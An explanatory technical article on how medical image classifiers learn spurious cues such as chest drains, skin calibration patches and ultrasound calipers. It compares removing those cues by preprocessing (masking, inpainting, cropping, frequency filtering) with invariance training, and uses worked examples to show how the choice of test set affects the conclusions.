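# Removing spurious cues from clinical image classifiers by fixed preprocessing or by invariance training

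## Spurious cues in clinical images and two ways to remove them

Hospitals and research groups train neural networks to recognise disease in X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs of skin. Training adjusts such a network, called an image classifier, until its outputs match the diagnoses attached to a large set of images as closely as possible. This procedure does not restrict the classifier to features that a doctor would accept as evidence. Clinical images also contain traces of how staff took them, marked them up and treated the patient, and if one of these traces tends to accompany the diagnosis, the classifier can predict from the trace. Researchers call this shortcut learning. To prevent it, they can either remove the trace from the images before training or change the training so that the classifier does not depend on the trace.

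The standard example is the chest drain. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often let it out through a plastic tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A classifier trained on such data can score well by finding treated patients, who need it least, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill while a treated one is usually benign. Because a tube also means that clinicians already know about the problem, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, left out every patient with a tube when they searched 20,000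 studies for pneumothoraces that radiologists had missed.

Some notation helps. Let X be the image, Y the label (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none) and A the cue (1 if a drain is visible, 0 if not). Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded both Y and A for 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital, a cohort they had deliberately enriched to about 25% pneumothorax:

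| | Drain (A = 1) | No drain (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (Y = 1) | 581 | 179 |
| No pneumothorax (Y = 0) | 293 | 2,009 |

Most images sit in the two cells where drain and disease agree. The other two cells hold the counterexample images, those whose cue and label break the usual pattern, and there are 472 of them. They exist for ordinary clinical reasons. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid, pus or blood from around the lung, and surgeons leave them in after chest operations, as Barković, Grgić and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contemporary Pleural Drainage in Adult Practice*; a small pneumothorax without symptoms, on the other hand, may need only observation. (Some of the 293 may not be true negatives. Rueckel and colleagues concede that a drained patient can have a remnant of air too small to show on the film.)

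### Why ordinary training uses the drain

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier f with the smallest average error on the n training images:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss ℓ grows as the output departs from the label. The formula has no term for the cue A, which reaches the classifier through the pixels of X. It treats the pixels that show the cue the same way as the pixels that show the lung.

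On a training set with the proportions of the Munich table, a classifier that ignores the image can do no better than output the overall rate, 25%, every time. Its average cross-entropy (the usual loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily) is 0.56. A classifier that uses only the drain can output 66% for images with a drain and 8% for the rest, which lowers the loss to 0.38 without any information from the lung. Learning to read the lung lowers the loss further, but as long as some lungs are hard to judge, the drain still helps predict the label on the training images, so the best available f uses both. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, extend the argument to frozen encoders, large pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features for a small classifier to use. If the drain is recoverable from those features and correlates with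 the label, nothing in the training objective keeps the small classifier from using it.

The speed at which networks learn spurious cues probably makes the problem worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified mathematical model of a network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is frequent in the data and stronger than the real signal. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, on a small artificial problem. Neither proof covers chest X-rays, but the argument from the loss doesn't depend on these models and is enough to explain why a classifier learns to use the drain.

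### What counts as a cue, and what kinds there are

An artefact is any visible or measurable trace of acquisition, treatment or annotation. It becomes a spurious cue when it predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease, since it may not predict the label in other data. For example, a ruler beside a mole is an artefact, and it becomes a spurious cue if dermatologists use one only for moles that worry them rather than for every mole. Spurious cues are commonly called "shortcuts", but *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses that word for a classifier's decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions, rather than for the feature in the image.

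Cues have several origins, and *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of most of them. The drain comes from treatment. Other cues come from annotation. Sonographers put measuring calipers and text on fetal ultrasound images, mainly on the good ones, so the marks predict which standard view the image shows. Cues also come from image acquisition. Each hospital's scanners and protocols give its images a recognisable style, and if one hospital specialises in cancer, its style predicts cancer. The patient's demographic group can also be a cue. Networks can readily infer sex or race from a chest X-ray, and either helps them predict a disease that is more common in one group in the training data.

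It is not always clear whether an image feature is a spurious cue or evidence of disease. Lin and colleagues count the motion blur that a Parkinson's tremor leaves on an MRI scan as a shortcut, yet the disease does cause the blur. Differences in prevalence between patient groups can also be real and persist from one hospital to the next. A drain is easier to classify as a spurious cue, because it results from a decision a doctor has already made. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly this distinction the main division in its taxonomy. It separates patient-level confounders, such as sex or anatomy, from environment-level ones, which it divides into external objects (devices, image tags) and properties of the imaging itself (noise, blur, intensity).

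When one is trying to remove a cue, its form matters more than its origin. A localised cue, such as a drain or a caliper, occupies a distinct region, while a diffuse cue, such as scanner noise or overall brightness, affects the whole image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) simulates the two forms with a small square and with random noise added to every pixel. One machine can produce both. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the images from one manufacturer's equipment carry a letter "R" in the corner. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether their classifier was responding to that letter or to the equipment's noise pattern.

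The difficulty of deleting a cue also depends on its position. A ruler usually lies beside the mole, on skin of no diagnostic interest, so deleting it loses little diagnostic information. A chest drain runs into the space where the air of a pneumothorax collects, so deleting it means editing the part of the image needed for the diagnosis. A diffuse cue overlaps the whole image, including the anatomy being assessed.

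### The two remedies

The first remedy applies a function g to every image and then trains as usual:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big), \qquad g \text{ fixed beforehand}$$

The function might black out a rectangle, crop the image to the lungs, or find the drain and paint plausible tissue over it. The second remedy trains on the original images and changes what training rewards:

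$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\, R(f)$$

The penalty R(f) measures how far the classifier's internal features or its outputs depend on A, and λ sets how heavily that dependence counts relative to diagnostic error. The weights w₁ to wₙ in effect change the sampling, since a large weight on the 179 undrained pneumothoraces does much the same as showing them to the classifier more often. A method may use the penalty, the weights or both. If λ is zero and all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

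The function g must remove the cue from each training image and, usually, from each new image that the finished system receives. Most penalties and weighting schemes require only a label for whether each training image contains the cue, not the cue's location, and the trained classifier takes raw images. If g removes every trace of the drain, later training cannot recover it. A penalty leaves the drain in the image, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy on the training data and independence from the cue.

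The labels "non-adaptive preprocessing" for the first remedy and "adaptive invariance training" for the second are not standard. Boland and colleagues divide the field into data-centric and model-centric methods, and *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into data-level and model-level methods. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) uses an older scheme of pre-processing before training, in-processing during it and post-processing after it. Post-processing includes the recalibration that Kina and Petersen apply to drain-dependent classifiers. These schemes mostly agree with the split between g and R, but they differ from it on resampling and reweighting, which both Boland and colleagues and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues place on the data side. Boland and colleagues also place Just Train Twice there, although it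 uses the accuracy of a first model to choose which images to emphasise.

A method is adaptive if its loss, sampling or updates push the classifier away from the cue during training. Just Train Twice is adaptive by this definition. A resampling plan drawn up in advance is a borderline case because it does not respond to the classifier, but it belongs with the adaptive methods because it leaves the drain in the images and changes only how the classifier is trained. A cleaning step can itself be a trained neural network and still be non-adaptive, provided that its developers freeze it before they train the diagnostic classifier. If the two networks learn together, the method is adaptive.

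### Test sets that separate the cue from the disease

The usual score for a classifier is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets it as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased case scores above a randomly drawn healthy one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 healthy cases tend to score higher than diseased ones. AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, so the enrichment of the Munich cohort does not distort it, but it does depend on which cases and controls are in the test set.

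An ordinary test set is a random sample of the data that supplied the training images, so it has the same correlation between drain and disease. In a balanced test set the two are unrelated, for example because each of the four combinations of drain and disease has the same number of images. An inverted test set reverses the correlation. In its extreme version, which Kina and Petersen call misaligned and Juodelyte and colleagues call out-of-distribution, every diseased image lacks the cue and every healthy one has it. Boland and colleagues add a clean test set, without the cue. All of these test sets need reliable cue labels and enough counterexamples, and both can be scarce. Kina and Petersen's balanced sets contain 100 images each. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays that an automatic labeller had marked as drain-free and found drains in three.

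An external test set comes from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested on ChestX-ray14. Such a test is valuable, but it does not isolate the classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. Scanners, patients and labelling habits change at once, while drains may well remain a cue for pneumothorax because doctors at the second hospital also use them to treat it.

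A calculation on the Munich table shows how the choice of test set can reverse a conclusion. It compares three hypothetical classifiers. The first responds only to the drain, and the second uses only the lung, with a moderate AUROC of 0.75. The third combines the second's lung score with the drain in the way that minimises the training loss. The calculation assumes that lung scores follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread in sick and healthy patients, and that the drain does not affect them. The inverted set here swaps the table's two columns within each row.

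| Classifier uses | Ordinary test set | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Lung and drain | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Lung only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose a remedy works perfectly, so that the combined classifier now uses only the lung. Its AUROC on the ordinary test set falls from 0.89 to 0.75, and a developer with no other test set would conclude that the remedy had ruined a good classifier. But its predictions from the lung are exactly as good as before, and its score fell only because it no longer recognises patients who had already been treated. Juodelyte and colleagues observed the same divergence in reverse. As they strengthened the correlation between an artificial cue and the label, AUROC rose on the ordinary test set and fell on the inverted one.

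The gain is easier to see in patient counts than in AUROC. At a predicted probability threshold of one half, the combined classifier flags 88% of the drained pneumothorax cases and about 4 of the 179 undrained ones. The classifier that uses only the lung flags about 44 of those 179, with fewer false alarms overall. It detects a quarter of all cases, compared with two thirds for the combined classifier, but nearly all of the difference is patients who already have a chest tube.

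A high score on the inverted set does not prove that a remedy worked either. A remedy that overcorrects, so that the classifier treats a drain as a sign of health, would score higher there than one that removes the dependence exactly. With the drain's influence reversed at full strength, the combined classifier would score 0.89 on the inverted set and 0.29 on the ordinary one. The balanced set reveals both kinds of error, since a classifier that relies on the drain in either direction scores 0.64 on it.

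## Finding artefacts and deleting them before training

To delete a cue, developers find it, mark the pixels it occupies, remove or replace those pixels, and train the classifier as usual. New images need the same cleaning, because otherwise they contain objects that were absent from the training images. Any cue that nobody noticed stays in the data, as does any part of a cue that was left unmarked.

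### Finding the cue and marking its pixels

Searching for artefacts usually produces a binary mask, an image the same size as the original whose pixels are 1 where the artefact lies and 0 elsewhere. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) made such masks by hand for part of ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 magnified photographs of skin lesions. To mark surgical ink, annotators laid a half-transparent black layer over the photograph and traced the ink in bright green. For vignetting, the dark ring that a round lens leaves around the picture, they fitted a circle to the unaffected centre and marked everything outside it. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks and two checked the vignetting masks. The team found vignetting in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621.

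Tracing every hair by hand would take far longer, so Wegley and colleagues marked hairs and rulers with ChimeraNet, a segmentation network (one that labels each pixel), and corrected its output where necessary. In an earlier test on similar images, ChimeraNet had labelled 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover, was only 0.65. The figures differ because hair occupies so few pixels that a network can miss much of it and still label nearly the whole image correctly, which makes the Jaccard index the more useful measure for deletion.

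Newer detectors have higher reported overlap. In *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout*, Saad and Mahi (2025) trained one on 500 skin images with detailed hair masks and reached a Jaccard index of 0.93 in cross-validation. This average covers both hair and background, and background is easy to label, so the overlap for hair alone is probably lower. Neither group trained a diagnostic classifier on cleaned images, so the effect of these masks on diagnosis is unknown.

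All of this requires someone to know what to look for. Attribution methods instead estimate which parts of an image influenced a trained classifier's output. Grad-CAM computes a coarse heat map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. LIME divides the image into small regions, hides different combinations of them, and records which regions raise the probability of the predicted class. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) applied both methods to every test image, rather than a few selected examples, and combined the results. For classifiers of whole chest X-rays, the results often highlighted the upper corners, where hospitals print text. One label, "AP Portable", marks images from the mobile machines that staff use for patients too ill to stand.

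A heat map is much less useful when the cue is spread across the image. Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that experts see no sign of a patient's race in the images from which networks infer it. A heat map centred on the lungs therefore does not rule out a spurious cue.

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, can be inspected more directly. They cut an image into square patches, and components called attention heads weight the patches against one another. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of one widely used transformer and found one that favoured printed text. On one X-ray it put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, where an even spread would give 0.5%. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, this head gave the corner more than twice as much attention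 as the centre of the image. The network had been trained only on everyday photographs, so the head probably responds to high-contrast detail in general. Fine-tuning the whole network on X-rays left the pattern in 121 of the 123 images.

But attention to the text does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off this head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. With three suspect heads off, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the diagnosis hardly depends on the text. Comparing the diagnoses before and after deleting the text could distinguish the two explanations, but they compared only the attention.

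### Removing or replacing the marked pixels

Given an image x, a mask m and a replacement image r, the basic operation is

$$g(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot r$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was outside the mask and takes its values from r inside it.

In constant masking, r is a single value such as black or the image's average grey. The method assumes that the hidden pixels hold no diagnostic information and that the classifier will not respond to the blank shape. Muhumuza and Kalenzi saw the second assumption fail. After they covered the printed text with grey, the head's attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but its attention to the corner rose as well, because a flat grey square also stands out. (Deletion can create new cues in this way, as the next section describes.)

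Inpainting estimates r from the surroundings. Simple versions interpolate across the hole or fill it inward from the edge. Neural versions learn from intact images in which developers have cut artificial holes. All of them assume that the surrounding tissue predicts what the artefact hides. This is reasonable for a sticker on plain skin but doubtful for a caliper lying on the organ it measures. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi inpainted the text instead of greying it out, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by half in the affected images and stayed level in the others.

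Cropping keeps the organ and discards the rest, so it needs a mask of the organ but not of the artefact. It can therefore remove cues that nobody has identified, provided they lie outside the organ and the disease lies inside it. A chest drain that runs into the lung field stays in the image. The crop can follow the organ's outline or use a rectangle around it. In *Improving Classification Model Performance on Chest X-Rays through Lung Segmentation*, Azimi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose the rectangle because segmentation networks can miss parts of a lung that disease has deformed, and those parts hold much of the evidence.

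For a diffuse cue there is no region to mark, but it may have a characteristic frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The filter multiplies this spectrum by a mask M and transforms the result back:

$$g(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

A low-pass filter keeps the coarse patterns and blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones and leaves mostly edges. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a mask with a sharp cutoff adds ripples near edges.

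Frequency filtering works if the cue and the disease occupy different frequencies. Regular stripes are the ideal case because they appear in the spectrum as isolated bright points. Scanner style may be harder to isolate. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), classifiers could still tell with high accuracy which dataset a non-medical image came from after low-pass or high-pass filtering, at most cutoffs. Filtering may also remove signs of the disease. *FDP* (2025) reports that lesions in brain MRI scans tend to be smooth and faded steadily as a high-pass filter's cutoff rose, while anatomical boundaries lasted longer.

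*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) trains a "lens" to find and fill the cue in a single step. The lens sits in front of the classifier and consists of one network that produces the mask m and another that produces the replacement r. Training rewards the lens for making the classifier fail and penalises it for altering more than a set share of the image, which steers it toward small, highly predictive features. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, a dot was added whose colour gave away the class. Accuracy on clean images was 28.5% without the lens and 70.5% with it, compared with 75.1% when the training data had no dots. The gain was smaller for a watermark across the whole image, from 52.4% to 61.0%. On chest X-rays the lens removed text and markers from the corners, but Müller and colleagues had no cue-free test set and could only compare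 heat maps.

This method is adaptive because the lens and classifier train together. It also assumes that the cue is smaller than the real evidence, which would not be true for a small lung nodule.

### Coloured patches in skin images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested the pipeline on coloured calibration patches in images from the ISIC archive. The patches appear in almost half of the benign images (8,973 of 19,298) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so every lesion pictured with a patch in this dataset is benign.

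Nauta and colleagues reused masks that another group had made by comparing colours with average skin. Some of these masks left a rim of the patch uncovered. An inpainting network fills a hole by extending what surrounds it, so it could have used the rim to restore the patch, and they enlarged every mask slightly to prevent this. They took a network trained to complete celebrity faces and retrained it on patch-free skin images with random elliptical holes near the border. They then trained the same standard classifier twice, once on the original images and once on the inpainted ones.

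For testing, the researchers removed the patches from benign images and pasted patches into 361 malignant ones, excluding cases where the patch overlapped the lesion. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the classifier labels benign, and sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that it labels malignant.

| Test images | Measure | Trained on originals | Trained on inpainted images |
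|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch present | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch inpainted | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Malignant, unaltered | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The original classifier missed four in five cancers that had a patch beside them. Retraining on inpainted images removed most of the dependence on patches in benign cases but only part of it in malignant ones, where a pasted patch still lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. This drop is surprising because the patches had been removed from the training images. To check whether the pasted patches were hiding useful skin, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas instead, and the large drops disappeared. They suggest that the patch is an unfamiliar object that makes the output unreliable.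 Whatever the reason, the classifier trained on clean images was unsafe on uncleaned ones, so images must also be cleaned when the system is in use.

Retraining changed the overall results on the ordinary test set only slightly, with sensitivity falling from 0.902 to 0.868 and specificity rising from 0.750 to 0.775. But the original specificity of 0.750 was an average of near-perfect performance on benign images with a patch and 0.537 on those without. Patched lesions may also be easier to recognise as benign, since the retrained classifier classified 99.3% of them as benign after inpainting, compared with only 58.6% of benign lesions without patches. A trace left by the inpainting could produce the same pattern.

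### Text and calipers in fetal ultrasound

Skin is fairly uniform and the patches mostly lay beside the lesion, but the marks on an ultrasound scan often cover the anatomy itself, which would seem to call for better inpainting. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared simple and elaborate methods on third-trimester scans. The classifier had to label each scan as the standard view of the head, abdomen or femur, or as something else. Both the text and the layout of the calipers on a scan indicate which view it is.

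The marks over the anatomy were always yellow, so a colour threshold could find them without a trained detector. Mikolaj and colleagues enlarged the mask a little and tried four simple ways to fill it: black boxes, random noise matched to the surroundings, interpolation, and fast marching, which fills the masked area inward from its edge. They also trained two neural networks, a U-Net and a generative adversarial network (GAN), to generate the whole image without marks. All 2,830 images in the training set had marks. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs.

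| Training images | Test: marks | Test: no marks | External, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| GAN | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| U-Net | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |

On unmarked images from the same screening programme, every method beat training on unaltered images by at least six percentage points. Even black boxes produced most of the gain, although their positions still reveal where the calipers were. A smoother fill added about two points. The neural networks did no better than interpolation, perhaps because the U-Net's training targets were interpolated images and the GAN's training data also came from them. A network with better targets might improve on this. The remaining gap between marked and unmarked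 images may come from image quality, since the unmarked ones received lower quality scores.

None of these deletion methods helped on 9,056 scans from another country. Accuracy stayed near 80% with or without deletion, and no difference was statistically significant. The marks were probably not the main obstacle there, because the external scans also included the second trimester and a different mixture of "other" views. Adding real unmarked images to the training set improved external accuracy more than any form of deletion. When Mikolaj and colleagues trained on a mixture in which 23% of the images had no marks to begin with, the unaltered images gave the best external accuracy, 84.7%. Black boxes gave 80.9% and the U-Net 81.3%, both significantly worse.

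Lin and colleagues later applied the same kind of inpainting to a different task, outlining fetal organs in 3,775 scans. Text and calipers acted as cues there too, and a network trained on inpainted images did substantially better on scans without text or calipers. Inpainting research has since moved to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *Echo-DM* (2026) uses one to remove ultrasound markers. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) lists 18 studies of artefact removal with such models, and most of them score the result by its similarity to a reference image, which reveals little about whether a classifier can still detect the cue.

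The simple pipeline is still in use. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification* (2026) masks everything outside the ultrasound field, finds coloured marks by thresholding, and fills them in with a classical inpainting method.

When an object covers too much of the scene to delete, developers can break its link with the label by adding more of it to the training images. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that marks, on video frames of gallbladder operations, where it is safe to cut. Surgeons' instruments are usually in the safe zone, so the network can use their position as a cue. The researchers pasted pictures of instruments at random positions in the training images. Agreement between predictions for pairs of frames that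 differed mainly in instrument position then rose by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the worst cases.

### Lung segmentation in chest X-rays

Cropping a chest X-ray to the lungs removes corner text, shoulders and background at once. Between 2021 and 2022, several groups reported benefits from this, but their evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest.

Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs in 2,678 X-rays from eight sources. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. They regard the lower score as more realistic, and a second test partly supports this. Networks trained to identify an X-ray's source scored 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on masked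 ones, so masking removed some source information but left much of it. The test can't fully separate source from disease, however, because 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images came from one collection and 1,000 of the 1,016 healthy ones from another. Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks on some sources of COVID-19 images and tested them on others, with an F1 score of 0.74, but they used only masked images, so the result doesn't show how much masking helped.

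On the ordinary test, Azimi and colleagues' classifier separated normal from abnormal X-rays with an accuracy of 0.946 whether or not they cropped the images to the lungs. They based their case for cropping on a cross-test, in which the classifier trained on cropped images scored 0.928 on full ones, while the one trained on full images scored 0.870 on cropped ones. The lower score may mean that the second classifier relied on things outside the lungs, and its heat maps often highlighted the spine and breastbone. But cropping also enlarges the lungs in the frame, and a classifier can do worse at an unfamiliar scale without using any spurious cue.

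Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization*, added the processing steps one at a time in a study of 154 X-rays with a lung nodule and 93 without. Lung segmentation raised the internal AUROC from 0.676 to 0.726, and digitally suppressing the ribs as well raised it to 0.749. After they discarded the hardest nodule images to make the two classes equal in size, the AUROC was higher without segmentation (0.935) than with it (0.881). They attribute this reversal to cues outside the lungs that only the unsegmented images retained.

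Their 89% accuracy on external images calls for more caution. Segmentation alone did not help on these images, and the 89% came from combining it with close cropping and rib suppression. Every external image also came from a patient with lung cancer, so the figure is a sensitivity, and a classifier that reported a nodule in every X-ray would have scored 100%.

None of the three studies compares models trained with and without segmentation by testing them on both sick and healthy patients from a new hospital. That comparison matters because lung masks can lower accuracy at new hospitals, as the next section describes.

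### Markers that the detector misses

A detector rarely finds every artefact, and the ones it misses still predict the label. Suppose that 80% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones carry a marker, that the detector finds 90% of the markers in each group, and that deletion leaves no trace. The table shows the results for 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy images. Its last row is for a second detector with the same overall detection rate but different miss rates in the two groups.

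| Visible markers | Diseased | Healthy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 800 | 200 | 4 to 1 |
| After deletion, equal miss rates | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| After deletion, unequal miss rates | 96 | 4 | 24 to 1 |

When deletion misses markers at the same rate in diseased and healthy images, an image that still shows a marker has the same 80% probability of being diseased as before, but far fewer images show one. The AUROC of a classifier that used only the marker would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, and the correlation between marker and label falls from 0.60 to 0.14. Using the marker alone would have lowered the average cross-entropy in training by 0.19 before deletion, and now lowers it by only 0.01. Because a small gain remains, a classifier could still learn the marker, and it would then be misled by each of the 20 healthy images that still show one.

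The second detector also finds 900 of the 1,000 markers, but it misses 12% of those on diseased images and only 2% of those on healthy ones. This could happen if the clinic that treats the sicker patients uses a marker in an unusual colour. Of the 100 markers that remain, 96 are on diseased images, so a marker is now stronger evidence of disease than it was before the cleaning. The overall detection rate of 90% does not show this difference, so developers need to measure the rate separately in diseased and healthy images.

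## New cues and lost tissue after deletion

Deleting a cue changes the image, and that change can also mislead a classifier. If developers edit mostly images of one class, the trace of the edit predicts the label. If they black out everything around an organ, the outline of what remains carries information about the patient. Covering or cropping out tissue can also remove signs of the disease.

### Traces of removal as cues

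In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 diseased images and 200 of 1,000 healthy ones carry a marker. This time the detector finds every marker, and the developers cover each one with a grey box. The boxes are on the same images as the markers were, so a classifier that used only the boxes would have an AUROC of 0.80, the same as one that used only the markers.

Inpainting does better only if the classifier fails to recognise the filled areas. Suppose it recognises a fraction d of them and never mistakes an unedited area for a fill. The fills alone then give it

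$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8d - 0.2d) = 0.5 + 0.3d$$

which is 0.65 when d is one half. A network may recognise fills that a person would overlook, because simple inpainting leaves an area smoother than the grain around it. Plain fills are easier still, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi found when a grey square drew the attention of their transformer.

Coloured patches in skin images are an extreme case. In that dataset only benign lesions have them, so a classifier that recognises the fill left by removing a patch can infer that the lesion is benign. Developers can test whether a classifier relies on the fill by making the same edit to images that never had the cue and seeing whether its output changes. Nauta and colleagues in effect did this when they inpainted areas of malignant images. Sensitivity did not fall sharply, so their classifier probably did not rely much on the fill.

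The usual precaution is to edit both classes at the same rate. In the example, developers would inpaint a marker-free area in 600 of the healthy images, so that 800 images of each class contain a fill. The extra fills must match those that replaced markers in size and position, or those properties would predict the label. The extra fills also hide 600 areas of tissue that no marker had covered.

### The same edits for every class

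*SilverLining* (2026) builds this precaution into an automatic cleaning method for localised and diffuse cues. The method finds suspect parts of the images, edits them in a pattern that is consistent across classes, and produces a cleaned dataset for ordinary training.

For localised cues, the method divides each image into square patches. A preliminary network gives every patch an attention weight, and the method masks the patches with the highest weights in each batch of images. The setting K is the fraction of patches masked. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so K = 1/128 masks two patches per image on average.

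For diffuse cues, the preliminary network examines the image's frequency spectrum instead. One test made normal X-rays brighter and pneumonia X-rays darker. The network gave most weight to the centre of the spectrum, which encodes average brightness. Setting a suspect frequency to zero would damage the image when the method converts the spectrum back, so it blends in the same frequency from a reference image that lacks the cue:

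$$\tilde{\mathcal{F}}(\omega) = \beta\,\mathcal{F}_{x}(\omega) + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{ref}}(\omega)$$

Here ω is a suspect frequency, and β is 0.95 in all the experiments.

*Supplementary Material for SilverLining* gives two incompatible rules for choosing the reference. One passage takes it from the same class as the image, and another takes it from a different class to avoid adding class-specific patterns. A reference from the other class adds some of that class's real signal, while one from the same class may add a second cue that the class shares. At β = 0.95 either effect should be small, but the formula would also leave 95% of any brightness difference between an image and its reference. That seems too little correction to explain the method's results on diffuse cues, so the actual blending may differ from this description.

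Those results come from small photographs of animals, with artificial cues in 95% of the training images and none in the test images. With a localised cue, AUROC was 0.77 after ordinary training, 0.79 after naive masking and 0.87 after SilverLining. The small gain from naive masking is consistent with the masks having become a cue themselves. With a diffuse cue, SilverLining raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.87. Randomly varying the brightness of the training images, which is a much simpler method, gave 0.82.

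When the images contained both kinds of cue, SilverLining reached 0.83, compared with 0.77 for ordinary training. Handling both together matters because a classifier that loses one cue can rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) documents this in everyday photographs, where reducing reliance on one cue increased reliance on others.

A sensitivity analysis on chest X-rays varied K. More masking removes more of the cue but also more of the lung. The patch counts below are averages per image.

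| K | Patches masked | AUROC, localised cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 0.5 | 0.879 |
| 1/256 | 1 | 0.894 |
| 1/128 | 2 | 0.930 |
| 1/64 | 4 | 0.924 |
| 1/32 | 8 | 0.907 |

When the method masks fewer than two patches per image, enough of the cue remains for the classifier to use it. When it masks more than two, it begins to remove useful tissue. Masking too little lowered AUROC more than masking too much here, by 0.051 at a quarter of the best amount and by 0.023 at four times the best amount. The amount mattered less with a diffuse cue, where AUROC stayed between 0.971 and 0.985. Developers can find the best amount only with a test set that breaks the training correlation. On an ordinary test set, the leftover cue would raise the score, so they would tend to mask too little. The supplement therefore recommends a test with reversed cues. On medical images with reversed cues, SilverLining reached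 an AUROC of 0.94.

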